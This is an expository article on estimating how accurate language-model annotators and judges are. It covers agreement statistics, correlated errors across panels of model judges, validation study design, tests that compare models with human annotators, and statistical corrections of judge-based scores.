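# Estimating the reliability of language model annotators, and how correlated errors weaken panels of them

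## Model annotators, reference labels and what reliability means

A model annotator is a large language model that assigns a label, a grade or a preference to an item, such as a social media comment, a web page, a patient's laboratory report or another model's answer. Researchers and companies long gave this work to people, but they now give much of it to models because models are fast and usually cheap. Other results depend on these labels, so it matters how often the labels are wrong and whether different models mislabel the same items.

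Model annotators work as judges or teachers. A judge's labels are used as scores for the outputs of other systems, while a teacher provides the labels that another model, called the student, learns from.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a judge to mark answers to 1,217 open-ended clinical cases. Physicians wrote 6,092 criteria for the cases, ten AI systems answered every case, and the judge decided which criteria each answer met, giving about 61,000 yes-or-no verdicts. The three senior physicians who checked the judge marked 1,296 each.

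Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used GPT-5.2 as a teacher for small classifiers that detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, while crowdworkers labelled 5,000 for $416. The researchers trained the same small models on labels from each source and tested all of them against human labels. Even cheap labels can cost too much at the scale of the web. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, needed to know which of 6.95 billion documents suit elementary school pupils. Labelling them all with Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have cost about $46 million, so Gemini labelled a subset, and small classifiers trained on those labels did most of the sorting.

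Low prices also explain the appeal of panels, which combine several annotators' labels for the same items. Hakimi and colleagues paid a tenth of a cent per label, and at that rate even a ninth annotator adds very little to the cost, but prices vary by model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of labelling one example at £0.41 for three crowd labels, no more than $0.0025 for one label from a self-hosted model, and about $0.36 for one from an expensive commercial model.

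The other attraction is the hope that models from different companies, having learned from different data, will make different mistakes, so that when one is wrong the rest will outvote it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces this hope through the early panels of judges, which compared several smaller models with one large one. Panels usually combine labels by majority vote, so yes, yes and no become yes. Suppose three judges each label 80% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the vote is right on 89.6%. That figure is the independence prediction, the accuracy to expect if annotators keep their own error rates but err independently. If the three judges err on exactly the same items, the vote is right on 80%, and the two extra judges add no accuracy.

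### Checking an annotator against reference labels

A reference label is the label treated as correct when checking an annotator. It may come from an answer key, an expert or a vote among several people. The validation sample is the set of items that have both a reference label and a label from the annotator. In the medical study, the validation sample was the 1,296 judgments, and the reference label was the majority verdict of the three physicians, who did not see one another's marks or the judge's. The judge matched the majority verdict on 94.5% of the judgments.

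A reference label is only treated as correct, and it can be wrong. Hakimi and colleagues used the majority vote of crowdworkers as their reference label and had an outside expert relabel 120 of the items. The expert agreed with the crowd on 88.3% of them, so a model that gave the same labels as the expert would have been marked wrong on the other 11.7%. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, question whether every item has a single true label. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, they allow that the true label may differ between annotators, in which case some of the measured error is minority opinion.

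Once there is a validation sample, the basic record is the confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true label, how often the annotator returns each possible label. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the counts for a judge that looked for safety violations in 1,000 items:

| Reference label | Judge reports a violation | Judge reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
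| Violation | 63 | 20 | 83 |
| No violation | 133 | 784 | 917 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the annotator labels positive, here 63 of 83, or 76%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative, here 784 of 917, or 85%. Youden's J adds the two and subtracts one, which gives 0.61. A perfect annotator has a J of 1, and one whose labels carry no information has a J of 0.

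J is used because plain accuracy can favor the wrong judge when one label is rare. Collot and colleagues compare this judge with a second one that found only 47 of the 83 violations but raised 69 false alarms instead of 133. The second judge is more accurate, at 89.5% against 84.7%, but has the lower J, 0.49. A judge that reported no violations would be more accurate than either, at 91.7%, but its J would be 0.

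Cohen's kappa starts from agreement and takes out the part that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge in the table reports a violation on 19.6% of items, while the reference labels mark 8.3% as violations. Two annotators labeling at random at those rates would agree on 75.4% of items. The observed agreement is 84.7%, so kappa is 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.42 for the second judge, so kappa and J rank the two judges in opposite orders. Collot and colleagues object to kappa for this purpose because it measures how well two label sources agree and shifts with the rarity of the positive label. Their objection seems right when the reference labels can be trusted, but kappa is the natural measure for comparing two fallible annotators when neither's labels can be treated as the truth.

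In the medical study, the judge's kappa was 0.86, while individual physicians averaged 0.81 when measured against their colleagues. The physicians' individual kappas fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, so the reference label was least reliable on some of the criteria that mattered most.

Comparing kappa with raw agreement requires care because the two may be computed on different items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found raw agreement of 0.79 to 0.85 but kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. The raw figure excludes items that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The paper instead attributes the gap to chance agreement in a three-way choice between the first answer, the second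 answer and a tie, but a chance agreement of one third is too low to explain it, since raw agreement of 0.85 would still give a kappa of 0.78.

### Consistency, agreement and correctness

People use "reliable" for three properties of an annotator. Consistency means giving the same answer when asked the same question again. Agreement means giving the same answer as other annotators. Correctness means giving the right answer, which in practice means matching the reference label.

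*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling the same model again with the same prompt, rewording the prompt, and swapping in another model. The first two check consistency, and the third checks agreement. These checks are easy to run because they don't need reference labels, but without reference labels they can't test correctness. They are still worth running because an annotator whose labels change at random can't be right every time.

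A language model judge that always prefers the first of two answers will give the same verdict every time it compares the same pair in the same order. A second judge with the same bias will agree with it on every item. If the better answer comes first half the time, both judges are right on half the items, which is no better than random guessing.

Real judges show milder versions of this. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability (its agreement with itself across repeated runs) of 0.992, the highest of the judges they tested for it. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Its kappa with the labels in JudgeBench, which record which answer is objectively correct, was 0.29. Some of that consistency came from running every judge at temperature 0, which removes nearly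 all randomness from a model's output. Earlier work that they cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1.

A model can also give consistent scores that agree poorly with human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B grade 300 short answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. It repeated its exact score on 97.3% of them, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters.

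High agreement between models doesn't establish that they are accurate either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their shared pattern of judgments differed from the human consensus. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a firmer standard, the answer key to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The model gpt-4.1, released in April 2025, answered each question 50 times. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers were identical, and the repeated answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Claude models, which come from another company, chose some of the same wrong options, and for the two smaller Claude models the overlap was greater than chance would produce. Newer models get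 more of these questions right, but a high rate of repetition or agreement still has to be checked against an answer key before anyone can treat it as accuracy.

### When two judges err on the same items

Correlated errors are easiest to see in a count. Two judges label the same 100 items, and each gets 20 of them wrong:

| | Judge B right | Judge B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A right** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
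| **Judge A wrong** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the errors were independent, judge B would be wrong on a fifth of the 20 items that judge A got wrong, which is 4, but it is wrong on 12. The phi coefficient measures this excess. Its numerator is the number of items both judges got wrong times the number both got right (12 × 72), minus the number only A got wrong times the number only B got wrong (8 × 8). Its denominator is the square root of the product of each judge's wrong and right totals (20 × 80 × 20 × 80). Phi is therefore 800 ÷ 1,600, or 0.5. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both judges err on exactly the same items.

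Two judges with high error rates can share more mistakes than the 12 in the table even if their errors are uncorrelated. If each is wrong on 40 of the 100 items, independently of the other, both are wrong on 16, both are right on 36, and they split on the other 48, so phi is 0. Further judges with independent errors would outvote many of those 16 shared mistakes. The 12 in the table are harder to outvote if whatever misled the two judges also misleads the next one.

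Only the judges' errors have to be independent. Good judges' labels will still agree often, because both judges follow the truth. Two judges who are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items, with independent errors, give the same label on 68. Statisticians call this requirement conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one judge's label gives no information about another's. Under this assumption, if two judges each have a sensitivity of 80%, we expect both to catch 64 of 100 real violations and both to miss 4.

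Phi computed over all items at once can be positive even when two judges' errors are conditionally independent given the true label. Suppose that half of 100 items are violations, and that each judge misses 40% of the violations and never raises a false alarm. Each judge is then wrong on 20 items. If their errors were independent across all 100 items, they would share 4 mistakes on average. With conditional independence they share 8, and phi is 0.25, because both judges make all their mistakes on violations. Testing whether conditional independence has failed therefore requires a separate calculation for each true label.

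Annotators' errors can be correlated because some items are difficult. Chew and colleagues describe ambiguous items that lead careful annotators to make the same mistake, even with no contact or shared training. For models, Kohli measured the total overlap in errors. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, and the majority vote of 100 human annotators supplied each reference label. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A third of the 1,000 pairs came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the 51 may reflect an unreliable reference label. Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent annotators whose average would vary as much as the panel's does.

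Anyone who wants to rely on model annotators therefore needs to know how good one annotator is, how much others add, and whether a simulation can answer either question. Simulation is appealing because it needs no human labels. A program draws the simulated judges' labels from assumed error rates, and whoever writes it also decides how often the judges err together. In the table above, that means choosing whether they share 4 mistakes or 12.

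## Measuring one annotator against reference labels

A validation study estimates how often an annotator labels a particular kind of item correctly. The first step is to choose a target population, meaning all the items whose labels someone plans to use. If a judge will grade answers from five chatbots, a sample of answers from only one of them is a poor test of the judge, because it may be more lenient towards another chatbot.

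The sample should be drawn at random from the target population. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers have used the verb "consider", sampled every combination of decade and genre in proportion to its share of the collection. The paper recommends a margin of error of one percentage point, which takes about 1,800 examples when the expected accuracy is 95%.

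Researchers should finalize the model, prompt and settings before they measure the annotator's accuracy. If they adjust the prompt until it does well on the validation sample, the measured accuracy will overstate accuracy on new items. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that read records of AI agents taking tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as a leaked answer. They developed the scanners on one set of records, then measured them on another without changing the scanners further.

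Annotators should write the reference labels before they see the model's labels, since they may drift towards them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) followed this rule when checking a model judge that detects replies in which a chatbot wrongly goes along with the user. Its annotators labelled 299 items independently, then discussed their disagreements and settled their final labels. Measured against the majority of those final labels, the judge caught every such reply (100% sensitivity) but also flagged one in seven of the others (85.7% specificity). Discussion probably improved the labels, but it also made the annotators agree more, so their agreement beforehand would better indicate how hard the task was.

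People who label blind can miss things that a model would find. In Mohl and colleagues' final test, the reviewers could see the scanners' output, which helped them confirm flaws that they had trouble finding unaided, but also meant that their labels were not independent of the scanners'. A compromise is to label blind first and then review some items with the model's answer in view. The second review should include items on which the person and the model already agreed, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement but never lower it.

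### Intervals and rare classes

Suppose a judge gets 90 of 100 sampled items right. Another 100 items would probably give a slightly different count, so the study should report an interval along with the 90%. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a judge finds 20 of 20 violations, that formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. A reported sensitivity of 100% is therefore hard to interpret without the number of positives it was measured on.

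Now suppose the validation sample has 400 items, of which 5% are positive:

| Reference label | Judge flags it | Judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Negative | 19 | 361 | 380 |

The judge is right on 94.3% of items. Its specificity is 95%, with an interval of about 92% to 97%. Its sensitivity is 80%, with a wider interval of about 58% to 92% because the estimate uses only the 20 positives. The judge could therefore be missing anywhere from about 8% to 42% of violations.

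These intervals also assume that the items are independent. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained annotators checked model labels on 60 chatbot replies, with three replies to each post. If a post is confusing, the model may mislabel all three replies to it, so an interval calculated as if the 60 replies were independent would be too narrow. Resampling whole posts instead of single replies avoids this.

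Random sampling is an inefficient way to collect rare positives. If 5% of items are positive, it takes 2,000 items to find about 100 positives. Stratified sampling divides the population by something easy to observe, often the model's own label, and samples more heavily where positives are common. For each benchmark, Mohl and colleagues sampled 25 records that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not.

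The results then need weights. Suppose the judge in the table labels 10,000 items and flags 875 of them, including 400 of the 500 real violations. The other 100 violations are among the 9,125 items it did not flag. Reviewers check 200 items from each group and find 91 violations among the flagged items and two among the rest. The unweighted sensitivity, 91 of 93, is too high because each sampled item from the flagged group represents 4.4 items, while each one from the other group represents 45.6. With those weights, the estimated sensitivity is 81%. If the reviewers had found one missed violation instead of two, the estimate would be 90%, and with four it would be 69%. The design gives a good estimate of how many flags are right, but the sensitivity estimate still depends on a handful of misses, and Mohl and colleagues' sensitivity intervals remained wide.

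Researchers also can't use an enriched sample to estimate how common the rare class is unless they undo the enrichment with weights. *What Users Cannot See* included extra replies from across the range of one model's scores for endorsing the user's view, and states that the sample was not meant for estimating how often replies endorse the user's view.

Sometimes the aim is only to show that flaws are rare. If 5% of records contain a flaw and a reviewer spots 80% of flaws, the reviewer has a 4% chance of finding a flaw in any given record and about a 5% chance of finding none in 75 records. Finding none in 75 records is therefore fair evidence that fewer than 5% of records contain a flaw. A scanner that spots only half of the flaws needs about 120 records to support the same conclusion. Mohl and colleagues used these figures to plan their sample.

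### Agreement, kappa and J when positives are rare

The same judge can look better or worse depending on how common positives are. The table below keeps sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 95% and changes only the share of positives:

| Share of positives | Accuracy | Accuracy if the judge flagged nothing | Share of flags that are right | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 94% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
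| 5% | 94.3% | 95% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 99% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.75 |

As positives become rarer, raw agreement rises even though the judge has not improved, while J stays the same. Kappa falls because two annotators who both answer "no" nearly every time will agree on almost every item by chance.

Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), which both rank judges the same way. They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges and defined the best judge as the one that most accurately ranked five AI models by violation rate. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1, a score that ignores correctly cleared items. The simulation favored balanced accuracy because each judge had the same error rates for every model it graded. Those rates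 were also drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing.

Kappa's fall can reflect a practical problem. When 1% of items are positive, 86% of this judge's flags are false. A company that only wants to compare the violation rates of two chatbots can correct for the false flags if it knows the judge's error rates. But if it deletes every comment the judge flags, it will mostly delete harmless ones, so it needs to know what share of the flags are correct.

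J also changes if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes between samples. A sample chosen to contain many violations may have a larger share of blatant ones than ordinary traffic does, and then the measured J will be too high.

### Comparing a model with a human annotator

None of these scores shows whether a model is good enough to replace a human annotator. People also disagree with the majority label, so 80% agreement may be poor on one task and better than a typical person's on another.

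*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares a model directly with human annotators. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. Suppose there are three people, A, B and C. The test sets A aside and counts, for each item, how many of B and C gave the same label as A and how many gave the same label as the model. Whichever of A and the model matches more of them scores a point, and both score a point if they tie. The test then repeats this with B set aside, and then with C.

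The model doesn't have to score as many points as the person, because its labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues allow a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model beats A if a t-test shows that its share of points is higher than A's share minus the margin. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple comparisons.

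The 20-point margin for experts is generous. If the model scores a point on 75% of items and an expert on 90%, the expert was strictly closer to the other experts on 25% of items and the model on only 10%. With enough items, the model still wins, because 75% is more than 90% minus 20 points, or 70%.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, though on one of the nine, which involved rating summaries, models passed only when the prompt included labelled examples. Passing also depended on which feature the model had to label. All the models tested on pictures of skin lesions passed on color features, such as a bluish glow, but they had trouble with shape features, such as an irregular border.

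A model that always gave the majority label would get a perfect score, so the test measures closeness to the group and cannot reveal the group's mistakes. The result also depends on who is in the group. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could help a model pass by comparing it with careless annotators, and they want studies to report how well the human annotators agreed.

The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is often impossible in crowdsourcing. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed that requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. In each round, a program draws items at random with replacement, picks three human labels for each item, and computes Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of annotators. It then replaces one of the three labels with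 the model's and computes alpha again. After several hundred rounds, the model passes if agreement fell by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of them.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, which is one minus alpha. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must be reliably above 0.56. The margin is very small when people agree closely. On a set of photo captions with a human alpha of 0.87, the best mixed panel reached 0.85, and no model passed.

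Omar and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. Each item had one of four labels, and six simulated people and one simulated model labelled it. Each annotator gave the true label except for a set share of the time, between 10% and 50%, when it gave a random label drawn in proportion to how common each label was. Models that were less noisy than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Noisier models passed less than 5% of the time. At any given rate of wrongly passing noisier models, the AltRA-Test passed more of the less noisy ones than the alternative annotator test or a similar earlier method, the Statistical Turing Test. Its results barely changed when each simulated person labelled only a few items.

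These simulations support the test for models that are clearly better or clearly worse than people. They provide little evidence about a model that is slightly worse, because the noise levels went up in steps of ten percentage points. Omar and colleagues also used the same simulations to choose the size of the margin. In a harder case, where half of all errors by people and the model gave the same wrong label, noisier models still passed less than 5% of the time. But when people and a model share a mistake, their agreement makes the mistake look correct, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect this.

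On real data, they tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. In their main setup, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Counting each model's best prompt raised that to 95 (47%), but part of the gain may be luck, since each model had up to five chances. One image dataset also had an independent answer key, which the average person matched 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This check covers only one dataset, but it doesn't depend on the simulation's assumptions.

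A pass means little when the human annotators hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their real datasets fall below that. A model can also pass overall but match some groups of people poorly. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed when all raters were pooled. Only one, Google's Gemma-3-12B, also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

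### When reference labels are wrong or disputed

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple example to show that wrong reference labels can give a flawed classifier the same score as a perfect one. If the reference labels are right on 90% of items, a perfect classifier scores 90%. A classifier that is right on only 80% of items also scores 90% if it repeats every mistake in the reference labels and makes its own on another 10% of items. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the classifier's errors relate to the human labelers' errors. Wrong reference labels can also make two models' errors look more correlated than they are.

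On subjective tasks, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against one person at a time and averaging the scores. If three people call a comment abusive and two do not, a model that sides with the two gets 0 against the majority but 0.4 on average against the individuals. They recommend the same method when a right answer exists but mistakes on obvious items do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones. When all mistakes are equally harmful, they prefer to wait for the true answer, such as a biopsy result, because a panel of any fixed size may give a different score than the true answer would.

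To put a model's score in context, they compute its rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined labels would score higher.

Disagreement among people can also make a model look surprisingly good. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of web pages with model-written labels, six people in two groups of three labelled 1,150 documents. Each person's average kappa was higher with two strong models than with the other people. We would expect this if the models made fewer random errors. If people are right on 80% of yes-or-no items and a model on 90%, with independent errors, two people agree on 68% of items but a person and the model agree on 74%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and the same pattern could arise if the models had picked up a bias that many people share.

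Adding annotators reduces only some kinds of labeling error. Chew and colleagues divide labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the steady tendencies of each annotator, and passing lapses such as fatigue. A vote among many people should remove most errors caused by lapses, and it can cancel tendencies that pull in different directions, but it can't correct the label when an item misleads nearly everyone.

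Even published answer keys contain errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for them in seven benchmarks by examining the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the version they used, the probability that a model matches the reference label is

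c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The floor c is roughly the chance of matching by guesswork, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong model would match. On a hard item with a correct label, stronger models match the label more often. If the label is wrong, they tend to match it less often. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, and flagged it if the ceiling of 0 explained the answers better.

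The method flagged 874 items. Of the 200 it ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. However, the labels used to check the flags came from GPT-5.4, which combined the verdicts of several strong models. Both the flags and the check depend on strong models rejecting the reference label, so a misconception those models share could cause a correct label to be flagged and then confirmed as wrong. Land and Bikel's reading of flagged items gives some independent support. In one item, the answer labeled as better stated that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

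They trace the errors to three causes. Some benchmarks label answers by a mechanical rule, so a response that meets a format requirement can be labeled better even when it is worse. Other errors come from older datasets that the benchmark's creators copied. The rest are in items with no single best answer, such as a geometry question where both responses give the correct angle and differ only in style.

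Labels that follow from how an item was made can also reward a judge for the wrong skill. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used surface features alone to predict the labels in five public datasets. When comparing pairs of answers, they matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would match about half. The creators of one dataset, RewardBench, tried to stop judges from scoring well by choosing the longer answer. They made sure that the better answer was no longer than the worse one, and as a result the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge can therefore beat guessing without understanding the answers, though the labels may still be right, since a longer or tidier answer may be better.

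Chen and colleagues also edited scientific claims and gave them to seven judges. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit preserved the meaning. They changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit altered whether the claim went beyond its evidence, although such edits should have changed the verdict. Adding pairs of edited items like these to a validation sample would expose a judge that gets good scores by reacting to style.

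Another approach is to find out how much of a model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, did this for four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher builds on a pupil's remark. After settling on reference labels, they gave the model's instructions to two new people who had not helped to write those labels. If the new people depart from the reference labels too, the task itself may be ambiguous. Xu and colleagues count near misses separately from errors of two or more steps on the rating scale. For each kind, if people err at rate h and the model at rate m, they attribute this much of the model's error to the task:

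h × m ÷ (h + m)

They attribute the rest of the error to the model. When they compared GPT-3.5 with the much newer GPT-5, the task's share of error changed by less than one percentage point on every task, and nearly all the improvement was in the model's share. They conclude that better models can't remove ambiguity. That is plausible, but some of this stability comes from the formula itself. If people err on 10% of items and a model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the task's share goes from 8% to 7.5%, whatever caused the improvement. The formula also uses only totals, so it gives the same result whether the people and the model were wrong on the same items or on different ones. Checking which items both got wrong would be a better test of ambiguity, and the second pair of annotators makes that possible.

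### Other items, prompts and model versions

Even a careful validation study covers only one model, with one prompt, on one kind of item. Mohl and colleagues found that their scanners' performance varied substantially with the benchmark, the type of flaw, and which of two models ran the scanners. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 29% of datasets when prompted to reason step by step, and on 53% when it took a majority vote over several prompts. Collot and colleagues point out that judges may favor their own answers or those of related models, so error rates measured on one chatbot's answers may be wrong for another's.

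When only the model or prompt changes, researchers can rerun the study on the same reference labels with little extra work, because people have already labeled the items. But if they keep using the same items to choose between prompts, those items gradually stop being a fair test, and the final measurement will need new ones. Researchers also need new reference labels whenever the model has to annotate a new kind of item.

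## Correcting scores for the annotator's measured errors

Once a validation study has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity, researchers can use those rates to correct the judge's scores. The score is usually a raw pass rate, the share of a model's answers that the judge marks as correct. Sensitivity here is the share of correct answers that the judge marks as correct, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong.

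A judge passes some answers because they are correct and others by mistake. If the model's true accuracy is θ, then

raw pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 63 of the 70 correct ones and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so the raw pass rate is 72%.

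The error is only two points because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at this accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with the same error rates to show that the bias depends on the model's accuracy. The raw score is too high for models below 75% accuracy and too low for models above it. A model that is right 30% of the time gets 48%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 36, because the equation multiplies every difference in accuracy by the judge's J, which is 0.6.

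Judging more answers doesn't remove the bias. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge on 1,000 answers at each of 21 true accuracies. At all but a few of these accuracies, the ordinary 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

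θ = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

For the model above, the corrected score is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60, or 70%. The numerator subtracts the 30% score that the judge would give a model with no correct answers, and dividing by J restores the differences between scores to their true size.

The correction is exact when the error rates are known exactly, but in practice they are estimates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, which lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity,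 because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

The formula can also return impossible values. A judge with a specificity of 0.70 should pass about 30% of a model's answers even if all of them are wrong. If it passes 25%, the corrected accuracy is −8%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because error rates measured on one set of items don't apply to another.

Lee and colleagues tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and estimated its error rates from a random 10% of them. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they studied. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

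### Reusing error rates for another model

Human labels are expensive, so one way to save on them is to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct the scores of many models. Lee and colleagues state the assumption this requires, which is that the judge's verdict must depend on whether an answer is correct and not on which model wrote it. If so, the error rates remain valid for a new model, even if it is much more accurate than the model on which they were measured.

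The assumption fails when a judge shares some of a model's mistakes. Suppose a second model is also right on 70% of questions, but the judge makes many of the same mistakes as this model. The judge's specificity on this model's answers is then 0.60 instead of 0.70. Out of 100 answers, it passes 63 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, so the raw score is 75%. The correction with the old error rates gives (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60, which is also 75%. The two models are equally good, but the second appears five points better. With the second model's own specificity, the correction gives (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.50, which is the true 70%.

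The raw scores of the two models differed by only three points, and the correction turned those three points into five. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) derives the general size of the error from borrowed rates:

error = (θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity) ÷ J

The changes are the judge's rates on the new model minus the borrowed rates, and J is the borrowed value. In the example, specificity changes by −0.10, so the error is 0.30 × 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or five points. If the borrowed J were 0.3, the same change would create a false gain of ten points. Weaker models can get this kind of false gain if a judge is more lenient towards their mistakes.

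### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a score is to measure the judge's average error directly, without separating it into sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and it makes no assumptions about how the judge works. For a pass rate, the estimate is

judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − (judge's pass rate on the labelled answers − human pass rate on the labelled answers)

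Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers from the first model and passes 72% of them. People and the judge both grade another 200 answers, chosen at random. The judge passes 73% of the 200 and people pass 71%, so the judge's pass rate appears to be two points too high. Subtracting those two points from 72% gives an estimate of 70%.

Subtracting the judge's average error removes the bias, but if the judge is poor it can also add so much noise that the human labels alone would have given a better estimate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, λ:

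human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

The estimate now starts from the human figure, 71%. The term in brackets compares the judge's pass rate on the labelled answers, 73%, with its pass rate on the rest, 72%. The difference suggests that the random sample happened to contain slightly too many good answers, so the human figure should come down a little. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method.

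When labels are yes-or-no and the number of judged answers is large, the best λ is the proportion of passed answers that are correct minus the proportion of failed answers that are correct. The judge in the example passes 72 of 100 answers, of which 63 (87.5%) are correct. It fails 28, of which 7 (25%) are correct. The best λ is therefore 0.625, and the estimate is 70.4%. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to correctness, the two percentages would be equal, λ would be 0, and the estimate would depend only on the human labels.

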